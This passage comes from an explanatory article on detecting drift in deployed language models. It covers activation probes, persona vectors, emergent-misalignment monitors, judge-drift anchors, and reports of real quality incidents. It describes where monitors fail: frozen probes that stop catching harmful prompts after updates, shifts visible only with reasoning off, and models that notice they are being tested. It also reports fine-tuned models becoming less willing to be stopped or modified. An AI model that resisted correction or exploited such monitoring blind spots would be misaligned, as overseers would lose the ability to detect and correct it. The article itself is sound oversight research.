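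Medium effort reduced the length of replies by 26%, and the older model's replies were about 23% shorter. In the daily record, the median length stayed between 588 and 606 tokens. This is better evidence against a hidden cut in reasoning effort than the accuracy scores are, but it is little evidence about changes that don't affect length.

The choice of questions also limits which failures the test can find. Suppose a server fault ruins 2% of replies at random. Accuracy on the 78 questions would fall by only 1.2 points, because the model already gets many of them wrong. LiveNerf would almost certainly miss that drop. Easy questions are better for finding such a fault. The project also asks 12 control questions a day, and if the model normally gets all of them right, the same fault would have about a 91% chance of causing at least one error in ten days.

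Selecting questions that give inconsistent results also brings in badly written ones. A review of 80 questions, two of which LiveNerf later dropped, found eight answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 ambiguous questions. If the answer key is wrong, a model can lose marks by improving. NinjaHawk kept the set unchanged because replacing questions halfway through would have altered the measurement. It also published an analysis of how much the doubtful questions affect the result.

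## Can internal measurements show a shift that the answers hide?

Customers of a commercial model see its replies and sometimes a few token probabilities. Its operator can also record the numbers the model computes before it writes. These numbers can change while the answers stay almost the same, so they may reveal a shift that a test of the answers would miss. They can also change when nothing harmful has happened, and an update to the model can make the instrument that reads them unreliable.

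### From activations to a score

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, often a few dozen. At each layer it represents every token by a list of several thousand numbers, called *activations*. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number. Traits such as honesty or cruelty often correspond roughly to a *direction* in that space, so activations from cruel replies lie further along the cruelty direction, on average, than activations from kind ones.

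The *projection* of the activations h onto a direction d of length 1 measures how far along it they lie:

h · d = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + h₃d₃ + …

In two dimensions, with d = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3, 1), the projection is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. If the same prompt gives h = (3, 2) after an update, the projection rises to 3.4. An operator can chart this number like any other score. The bets on an average, described earlier, need scores with fixed limits, so the operator would first have to cap the projection to use them.

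A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Most probes compute a weighted sum of them, add a constant, and flag the text if the result reaches a threshold. The weights come from labelled examples, such as prompts that people have marked as harmful or harmless.

### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* in 2025 as directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil and sycophancy, which is agreeing with users even when they are wrong. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) summarises the method. For each trait, an AI model writes five pairs of opposite instructions and forty questions, half for finding the vector and half for testing it. The model under study answers each question ten times under each instruction, and a judge discards answers that do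 not show the intended behaviour. The persona vector is the average activation over the remaining answers that show the trait, minus the average over those that show its opposite.

To check whether a persona vector affects behaviour, researchers add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes and see whether the replies show more of the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for the evil trait in which the model, asked what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet, advises taking the cash and returning the wallet empty.

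Moskvoretskii and colleagues built such vectors at 17 stages of training OLMo-3 7B, an open model. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early stages still changed the behaviour of the finished chat model. But the earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining. If the model moves one unit only along the later direction, its measured movement along the early vector is about 0.3 units. A vector from an old version can therefore point towards the right trait but give readings on a different scale.

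Projections also vary with the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks a related projection turn by turn in three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. The projection drifted away from the usual assistant role most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and stayed fairly stable in those about coding. An operator who averaged it over live traffic could therefore mistake an increase in therapy conversations for a change in the model. A monitor of the model itself should use fixed prompts.

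### Following seven traits during training

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues tried to detect it from activations in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, 2026).

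The researchers first found directions for seven traits in each original model: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Each direction came from five instructions that expressed the trait and five that contradicted it, combined with 30 questions. They read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model replied.

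Every ten training steps, the researchers ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the activations and projected the average onto the seven directions. They then subtracted the original model's values to get seven numbers showing how far the model had moved along each direction. Using these numbers from 624 checkpoints, they trained a random forest, a separate statistical model, to predict the share of replies that GPT-4o would judge misaligned. The monitor raised an alarm when the prediction exceeded 6%.

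The researchers then tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from three training datasets that they had not used to build it. The measured share was above 6% at 217 of these checkpoints.

| What the monitor reads | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| A persona vector for evil | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total distance the activations moved | 24.0% | 2.0% |
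| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Seven random directions missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, so the choice of traits clearly matters. The 468 checkpoints came from only 36 training runs, but even when Nghiem and colleagues resampled whole runs, the upper end of the 95% interval for the share missed with the chosen traits was only 3.6%.

The monitor gave little advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it triggered before the measured behaviour crossed 6% in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four. Its advantage is that reading activations on 115 prompts takes less compute than generating and judging replies at every checkpoint.

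Harmless training also changes a model's internal measurements. In a further test, Nghiem and colleagues trained the same models on dangerous answers to questions about extreme sports, and separately on harmless answers to the same questions. In Llama, the harmless training moved the seven numbers 72% as far as the dangerous training did, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high, because the monitor uses the pattern of the seven changes as well as their size. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones.

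These results depend on training the monitor with suitable examples. When trained without any harmful-advice datasets, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When its training data also excluded the one remaining dataset that made all four models misbehave, it missed 68%. A monitor trained on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and retraining it on that model's data reduced the misses to 16.4%. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when monitoring began.

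### A change that appeared when reasoning was off

Kaplan compared internal readings with behaviour in two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen can write out a chain of reasoning before it answers, and the operator can switch this off.

The behavioural test checked whether the model would decline resources or influence beyond what its task needed, and whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each disposition had its own set of 30 questions, with six paraphrases of every question. A third set contained 35 harmful requests. Another AI model classified the replies, and the score was the share it classed as aligned.

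Kaplan chose the two dispositions after a preliminary run in which the self-interest score fell by about 18 points while the overall score across seven dispositions hardly moved. Choosing a measure because it moved a lot tends to exaggerate the effect, so Kaplan wrote new questions for the main study. The self-interest score fell by 12 points on those questions.

Every version of a model answered every question twice, which provided the null test described earlier. On self-interest, two samples from an unchanged model typically differed by about three points. The classifier contributed 2% to 16% of the variability in the main comparisons, so a better classifier would have added little precision compared with more questions.

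For self-interest in Qwen with reasoning on, the smallest shift the test could detect with 80% power was about three points. For Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama, it was 6.5 to 11 points, because their scores started further from 100% and so varied more. Detecting a five-point shift in those cases would take 50 to 140 questions instead of 30. For the 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable shift was 11 to 23 points.

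Kaplan produced shifts with a known cause by fine-tuning the models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The baseline was the version trained only on correct answers, which separates the effect of harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. Kaplan then read the activations using code published by Nghiem and colleagues. The table shows the results for Qwen.

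| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in self-interest score, reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Change in self-interest score, reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |
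| Internal power-seeking reading, as a share of its full shift | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

With reasoning on, the version trained on 75% harmful answers scored almost the same as the baseline. The 90% interval for the change in its self-interest score was −2.9 to +0.9 points, which seems to rule out a large change. With reasoning off, the same version scored 30 points below the baseline. Llama, which has no reasoning phase, fell by 19 points when 75% of its training answers were harmful and by 31 points when all of them were.

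The match between the internal readings and the answers without reasoning is not very surprising, because Kaplan took the readings at the end of the prompt with reasoning switched off. The readings therefore describe the model's state before any reasoning could affect it. They show that training had changed the model, but they do not predict what it will answer after reasoning.

A little reasoning removed most of the difference. In a separate experiment, the fall at a 75% share was 21 points without reasoning and five points after up to 256 tokens of reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or a repeated sentence left a fall of about 15 points, compared with 23 without filler. This suggests that part of the effect of reasoning comes from merely having a reasoning phase, but the difference between filler and no reasoning was significant in only one of four comparisons.

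Qwen did not seem to plan something harmful and then write a harmless answer. In the 75% version, only 6 of 349 replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. Kaplan suggests that the training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning lets its earlier safety training take effect. Training on answers that include reasoning would help distinguish these explanations. A customer who cannot read activations can find much of the hidden shift by testing with reasoning both on and off.

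### What the internal readings leave open

Kaplan's internal readings were sensitive but not specific to harm. Training Qwen only on correct answers caused a large shift in its power-seeking reading, roughly double the further shift that harmful answers caused. If the harmful content added 100 units, the version trained on correct answers would read about 200 units above the original model, and the fully harmful version about 300. An operator who compared each new version only with the original would raise an alarm over the harmless one. To isolate the effect of harmful content, the operator also needs a version trained in the same way on harmless data.

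Changing the test prompts altered the readings by only 1% to 3% of the full shift, but repeating the 100% fine-tune with a different random seed altered the power-seeking reading by 16%. An error bar that reflects only the choice of prompts would therefore be far too narrow. This makes the reading of 20% at a 25% harmful share weak evidence by itself, although the steady rise at higher shares is much stronger evidence.

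The behavioural results have other limits. Scores for the same model differed by up to about three points between servers, and the comparisons with reasoning on used different servers. The evidence for the sudden drop at 90% comes from only one training run at each share (90%, 95% and 99%), though the three runs agree. Kaplan also discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again. In an experiment where long reasoning was cut short instead, scores still fell by about four points at a 75% share, even with 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so the discarded replies may have contained some of the shift. Both models are small, and the study tested deliberate fine-tuning rather than suppliers' updates.

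A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Kaplan found that Qwen explicitly mentioned being tested in its reasoning on 11% to 15% of the questions, both before fine-tuning and after training on medical advice. Two AI judges rated the questions 6 out of 7, on average, for how much they looked like a test. The shift was no larger or smaller on the questions that looked most like tests, but we can learn little from this about a model that hides a change on purpose.

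### When the instrument drifts

Many operators train a probe once and keep using it after the model changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this practice on two open models. The study measured each probe by its AUROC (the AUC of the previous section), which here is the chance that a positive example, such as a harmful prompt, scores higher than a negative one. Storing the model's numbers less precisely reduced the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with a small set of added weights caused a drop that large in 43%. Probes for private information degraded most. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still there but in a different direction.

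A probe can keep a stable AUROC and still stop working as intended, because operators use probes with a fixed threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In 18 comparisons, they then replaced the model with a later public version, kept the probe and threshold unchanged, and measured again.

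The worst case was the step from the base version of Mistral 7B to its instruction-following version. The share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. If an operator ran this probe on 500 harmless prompts a day, the number flagged would jump from about 5 to 76, and any of the charts described earlier would raise an alarm at once. No AUROC in the 18 comparisons changed by more than 0.006, and none of the comparisons met Duan's criteria for an outdated probe.

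As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose the scores of harmless and harmful prompts follow bell curves with averages of 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts. An update then adds 1.3 to every score.

| | Before the update | After, old threshold | After, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, harmless prompts | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
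| Average score, harmful prompts | 2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Threshold | 2.33 | 2.33 | 3.63 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 1% | 15% | 1% |
| Harmful prompts flagged | 37% | 83% | 37% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The AUROC depends only on how the prompts rank by score, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged. But if the threshold stays fixed, many more prompts score above it. The example comes close to the Mistral result, in which the share of harmful prompts flagged rose from 40% to 79%.

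Real updates also change the spread of the scores. In the example, increasing the standard deviation of the harmless scores from 1 to 1.3 without moving their average would raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 3.7%. Shire and Kim checked how much of the change in the false-positive rate the new average and spread explain, using 63 combinations of update and layer. Allowing for both reproduced the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of the combinations, compared with 73.0% for the average alone. The calculation cannot forecast the change because it uses scores from after the update.

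The opposite error, missing harmful prompts, is harder to notice because an operator who did not check the probe would see fewer alarms and take that as good news. When Mistral 7B Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the probe's false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its old value, but the share of harmful prompts it flagged also fell, from 74% to 37%.

How often this happens depends on the kind of update, though the study does not establish exactly how. In nine comparisons, mostly between a base model and its instruction-following version, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight. In nine comparisons between later versions or later stages of training, it at least doubled in two and at least halved in one. The two groups also differed in how the researchers formatted the prompts and chose the updates. The second group is closer to what happens when an operator replaces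 a chat model with its successor.

The threshold is simple to correct if the operator has kept the harmless prompts used to set it. The operator runs them through the new model and moves the threshold until it again flags 1% of them, which requires no new labels. With 1,000 stored prompts, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in each of the nine comparisons in the first group.

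An individual reset is less exact than those averages, because a 1% threshold set on 1,000 prompts depends on the ten highest scores. By chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%. The stored prompts must also resemble the ones the probe will be used on. Resetting the threshold does not restore the old detection rate either. In the Mistral example with the largest rise, the probe flagged 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after the reset.

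An operator should not apply the same repair to a monitor meant to measure drift in the model. Resetting a power-seeking reading to zero after every update would remove the change the monitor is meant to detect, just as a rolling baseline hides slow drift. The operator can instead keep the original reference and compare each update with a matched harmless one, as Kaplan did.

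## Did the system change, or the judge, or the inputs?

An alarm shows that a score has moved, but not why. If the assistant's measured rate of invented checks rises from 5% to 7%, the assistant may have got worse, the judge may have become stricter, or users may be sending more prompts that lead to invented checks. The right response depends on the cause, because withdrawing an update does no good if the judge changed, and recalibrating the judge would hide a real fault if the assistant got worse.

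### When only the mix of prompts changes

Suppose again that the assistant invents a check on 2% of factual look-ups and 10% of other prompts. When 62.5% of prompts are look-ups, the overall rate is 5%. If look-ups fall to 37.5% of prompts, the overall rate rises to 7%, although the rate for each type is unchanged. The operator can remove the effect of the mix by weighting the current rate for each type by its baseline share of prompts, as in the last column.

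| What changed | Share of look-ups | Rate on look-ups | Rate on other prompts | Overall rate | Rate at the baseline mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 2% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| The mix | 37.5% | 2% | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| The rates | 62.5% | 2.8% | 14% | 7% | 7% |
| Both | 50% | 2.4% | 11.6% | 7% | 5.85% |

When both the mix and the rates change, there is no unique way to divide the total change between them. In the last row, applying the old rates to the new mix gives 6%, so the mix seems to account for one point of the rise and the rates for the other. Applying the new rates to the old mix instead gives 1.15 points for the mix and 0.85 for the rates.

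Statisticians call a change in the inputs alone *covariate shift*, and a change in the outcome for a given input *concept shift*. The general form of the correction is *importance weighting*, which weights each observation by its kind's share of the period to be matched, divided by its share now. In the second row, each look-up has a weight of 0.625/0.375, or 1.67, and each of the other prompts has a weight of 0.6. Large weights make the result noisy. If look-ups fell to 5% of prompts, each would have a weight of 12.5, and the standard deviation of the reweighted daily rate would be 1.8 percentage points instead of 0.9.

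*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) uses this correction for credit-scoring models. It checks whether a changed population or covariate shift explains a drop in performance, and attributes whatever remains to the model. It therefore also attributes any unrecorded change in the inputs to the model. For example, if the "other prompts" became harder, the reweighted rate would rise even though the assistant had not changed. An average can also hide a large change for a few users, so *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) looks for subgroups with a large change before testing which inputs explain it.

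Sending the assistant a fixed set of prompts every day makes weights unnecessary. If the rate on this set stays at 5% while the live rate rises to 7%, a change in the live prompts is the likely cause, although the fixed set may lack the kind of prompt on which the assistant got worse. If both rates rise, the assistant or the judge has changed. The operator can tell which by rescoring a stored batch of old replies with the current judge. The replies cannot change, so a lasting shift in their average score must come from the judge.

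### Reweighting while the data arrive

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adds importance weights to the conformal test martingales described earlier, which bet that later observations differ from earlier ones. The ordinary version can raise an alarm over even a harmless change in the inputs. In *WATCH*, a model predicts an outcome from an input, and an observation counts as strange if the prediction is far from the outcome. The p-value is still the share of observations stranger than the newest one, but each earlier observation now has an importance weight.

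For example, suppose 80% of the earlier inputs were easy and 20% were hard, and every hard input gave a stranger result than every easy one. Now 80% of inputs are hard. A typical new hard input is less strange than half of the earlier hard ones, so its ordinary p-value is 0.10. With weights of 4 for hard inputs and 0.25 for easy ones, its p-value is 0.40. A bet that multiplies the money by 1.5 − p after each observation would have an average multiplier of 1.3 without the weights, even though the model has not got worse, and exactly 1 with them.

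The weights have to be estimated from the data. Prinster and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones and convert its output into weights. A second martingale monitors only the inputs, and the weighting starts when that martingale passes a threshold. Together, the two monitors suggest what caused a change.

| Input monitor | Weighted monitor | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
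| Alarm | No alarm | A mild change in the inputs, which the weights correct |
| Alarm | Alarm | A change in the inputs too extreme for the weights to correct |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |

The diagnosis can be wrong. Both monitors may raise an alarm if the inputs and the model's accuracy change together, but they would also do so for an extreme change in the inputs alone. The input monitor may miss a small change in the inputs.

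On medical spending data, the ordinary martingale raised alarms when the population changed in a way that did not make the model's prediction intervals less reliable. The weighted martingale did not raise alarms. For harmful concept shifts on three datasets, the weighted martingale's detection delays averaged 116 to 190 observations, compared with 537 to 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test of the model's risk. Most of this advantage disappears in the versions that control the average run length, where the delays were 102 to 156 observations for the weighted martingale and 111 to 193 for the risk test.

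The fifth version of the article adds an assumption the theory had lacked: given the set of past observations, the next one must not depend on their order. A user who rephrases a question after a bad answer breaks this assumption, so correlated live traffic is a problem here too. The experiments used tabular data and images, and did not test language models.

### Testing the judge with anchors

For a language model, the outcome is usually a judge's score, so a change in the judge would look like concept shift. Such changes are common. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared successive versions of AI judges that mark essays. All five updates changed how severely the judge marked, and four measurably changed its agreement with human markers.

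*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses two sets of e-processes to separate changes in the judge from changes in the system. The main set monitors live replies. A cheap judge scores every reply, and a strong judge scores a random 30% of them to correct the cheap judge's average error, as in Zhang and colleagues' estimate. Each combination of topic and quality, such as the correctness of creative writing, has its own e-process, which tests whether the average score has fallen by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. With six topics and five qualities, raising an alarm when any e-process reaches 30/0.1 = 300 limits the overall chance of a false alarm to 10%. Splitting by topic was necessary because a pooled monitor never detected a mild decline in one topic.

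The other set of e-processes monitors the strong judge. It uses an *anchor set*, here 200 fixed replies that people have already scored. At every fifth live reply, the strong judge also rescores one anchor chosen at random, which gives the gap

g = (judge's score − human score + 1)/2

The baseline q₀ is the original judge's average gap over all anchors. For each quality, one bet multiplies its money by 1 + λ(q₀ − g) and profits if the judge becomes harsher, and another multiplies its money by 1 + λ(g − q₀) and profits if the judge becomes more lenient. Suppose q₀ = 0.5, λ = 1, and the judge now gives 0.5 to a reply that people scored 0.75. Then g is 0.375 and the first bet gains 12.5%. The test raises an alarm when any of the ten bets reaches 10/0.1 = 100.

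The human scores cancel out of the average difference between g and q₀, so an operator could detect a change without them, using the original judge's stored scores. The operator needs the human scores to find out which version of the judge is closer to people's opinions.

The verdict depends on which alarm comes first and on a waiting period of W replies, called the guard window:

- If neither set raises an alarm, the verdict is "none".
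- If the anchors raise an alarm before the main monitor, or at most W replies after it, the verdict is "judge".
- If the main monitor raises an alarm and the anchors have not done so W replies later, the verdict is "system".

A change in the system cannot affect the anchors, so the chance of wrongly blaming the judge for it is at most 10%. There is no such limit on the chance of wrongly blaming the system for a change in the judge. A stricter judge lowers the scores of live replies as well as anchors, and if the main monitor reacts more than W replies before the anchors do, the verdict is "system". Li claims a guarantee against this error in the conclusion, but the proofs don't provide one.

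Li tested the method on streams of 1,200 assistant replies or summaries, with a change after the first 300. One real change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07. The other gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a stricter scoring prompt, which lowered most average scores by 0.04 to 0.23. The results for the stricter prompt use W = 300.

| Change in the judge | Material | Verdict "judge" | Verdict "system" | No alarm |
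|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, more lenient version | Assistant replies | 60 of 60 | 0 | 0 |
| New, more lenient version | Summaries | 50 of 60 | 0 | 10 |
| Stricter prompt | Assistant replies | 110 of 120 | 10 | 0 |
| Stricter prompt | Summaries | 120 of 120 | 0 | 0 |

Li gives the last result as 240 of 240, but the published counts add up to 120. The lenient version is an easy test of attribution, because the main monitor detects only falling scores and a lenient judge raises them. The stricter prompt is a better test. The system had also got worse in half of its runs, and the method still counts "judge" as the correct verdict. An operator who gets that verdict therefore has to recalibrate the judge and then check the system again.

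The usual alternative is to apply a z-test to a rolling window of anchor scores each time a new score arrives. At the 5% level, this test raised a false alarm in 75% of the unchanged streams of assistant replies and 67% of the unchanged streams of summaries, compared with 3% for the e-processes. A classical chart with a calibrated threshold kept its false alarm rate below 10%, but detected the lenient version in only 8% of the streams of assistant replies.

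Anchors need to be rescored often enough to reveal a change in the judge before the method attributes it to the system. When Li lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and rescored one of 50 anchors at every twentieth reply, the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs. With 200 anchors and rescoring at every fifth reply, it never did. The median detection delay was 420 replies (21 anchor scores) in the first set-up and 120 replies (24 anchor scores) in the second. Detection speed therefore seems to depend much more on how often anchors are rescored than on how many different anchors there are.

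The full method costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every reply. For the assistant's 500 daily replies, it would require 500 scores from the cheap judge, about 150 from the strong judge and 100 rescored anchors, at a total of roughly 50 cents a day at Li's prices. A version at 21% of the full cost missed most of the declines in the system.

### What anchors can miss

The verdict "system" covers any change outside the judge, including a change in the prompts. Monitoring each topic separately removes the effect of a changed mix of topics, but not the effect of harder prompts within a topic. The operator still needs reweighting or a fixed prompt set to distinguish harder prompts from a fault in the assistant.

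The anchors must also resemble the live replies. If the judge changes only how it scores computer code, and few anchors contain code, the main monitor may wrongly indicate that the system changed. People also have to score the anchors again when standards change. For example, if a company decides that its assistant should give shorter answers, the old human scores are no longer a good reference.

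Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured how well anchors represent other material by comparing old and new versions of judges on 48 anchor research proposals and on a larger pool. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but only 0.11 on the pool. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool. Anchors can therefore exaggerate or understate a change.

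An average can also miss the most important change in a judge. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each one. Zhang and Yang therefore recommend checking about 200 anchor scores in a fixed order before using a new judge. If the scores no longer separate good proposals from flawed ones, the operator should not use the judge. If the ranking has changed by more than the judge's own noise, the operator should rescore the old material or keep the old judge. Recalibrating is enough only if the whole scale has moved. Li's bets test averages, so they could miss a change in ranking that left the average gap the same.

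### Several changes that looked like one decline

Even when the system has changed, several changes can overlap. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces a month of complaints about its coding tool to three separate changes.

| Dates | Change | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
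| 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | Sessions with the same models after more than an hour idle |
| 16 to 20 April | A new instruction limited the length of replies | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* describes the combined effect as a vague, gradual decline. Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and neither its tests nor its staff's use reproduced the problems. An unrelated change to the display hid the bug in most sessions. The length limit had passed weeks of testing. Anthropic discovered its effect only by removing lines from the instructions one at a time and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

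The three infrastructure bugs of August 2025 had been similarly confusing. The misrouting described earlier began on 5 August with 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests and grew after a routine load-balancing change on 29 August. Between those dates, new deployments introduced two more bugs. One put stray characters into replies, such as Thai words in English text, and the other sometimes discarded the most likely token. The bugs affected different models and hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic tried its releases on small groups first, but its evaluations did not detect the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

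A pooled average dilutes such faults, just as it dilutes a change in one topic. Suppose misrouted requests fail 20% of the time and others 5%. If misrouted requests make up 0.8% of traffic, the overall failure rate rises by 0.12 percentage points, and if they make up 16%, it rises by 2.4. Comparing the two types of server would show the full 15-point difference in both cases.

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent Codex and found no single large cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that more sessions had become long enough for the software to replace the conversation with a summary, and tests confirmed that performance fell with each summary. That is partly a change in the inputs. The team also used a statistical model to relate user retention to software version, hardware, time of day and other features, and tested each type of hardware. Some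 older machines performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed them.

### Control groups and staged releases

A company can avoid much of this investigation by keeping some users on the old version. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, describe how Netflix does this with a *canary test*. Netflix randomly assigns a small share of users or traffic to the new software and a control group to a copy of the old. Both groups have the same mix of users, so a difference beyond chance must come from the software. The engineers use sequential tests that compare whole distributions, because an update might make a few waits much longer without changing the average.

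If the same judge scores both groups of an AI system's users, the control group serves the same purpose as the frozen copy described earlier. A rise in both groups' scores suggests that the update is not the cause. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) warns that the inputs may be changing during the comparison. If users are assigned to groups at random, such changes affect both groups equally, but the result may not hold for a later mix of prompts.

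If the assistant's operator gives a new version to 10% of users, detecting a rise from 5% to 7% with 80% power takes more than three weeks, compared with nine days for an even split. Both tests would take longer if replies from the same user were correlated.

Anthropic's reports do not test whether such designs would have found the causes sooner, but the timelines suggest that they would have helped. Keeping a random group on high reasoning effort after 4 March would have shown how much the lower default mattered. If Anthropic had also chosen at random, and independently, which users had their old reasoning deleted, it could have estimated the two effects separately even while they overlapped. Comparing old and new software among sessions resumed after an hour would then have exposed the bug. Comparing resumed sessions with uninterrupted ones would have been less reliable, because resumed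 sessions may involve longer and harder tasks.

The length limit arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, so users who switched models got both changes at once. Giving that instruction to a random half of each model's users would have separated their effects. For the 2025 bugs, splitting scores by server type, hardware and software version would probably have been more useful than a staged release of new models, because a routine load-balancing change increased the misrouting. But no design can reveal a fault that the scores don't measure, and Anthropic's trial groups had already failed for that reason.
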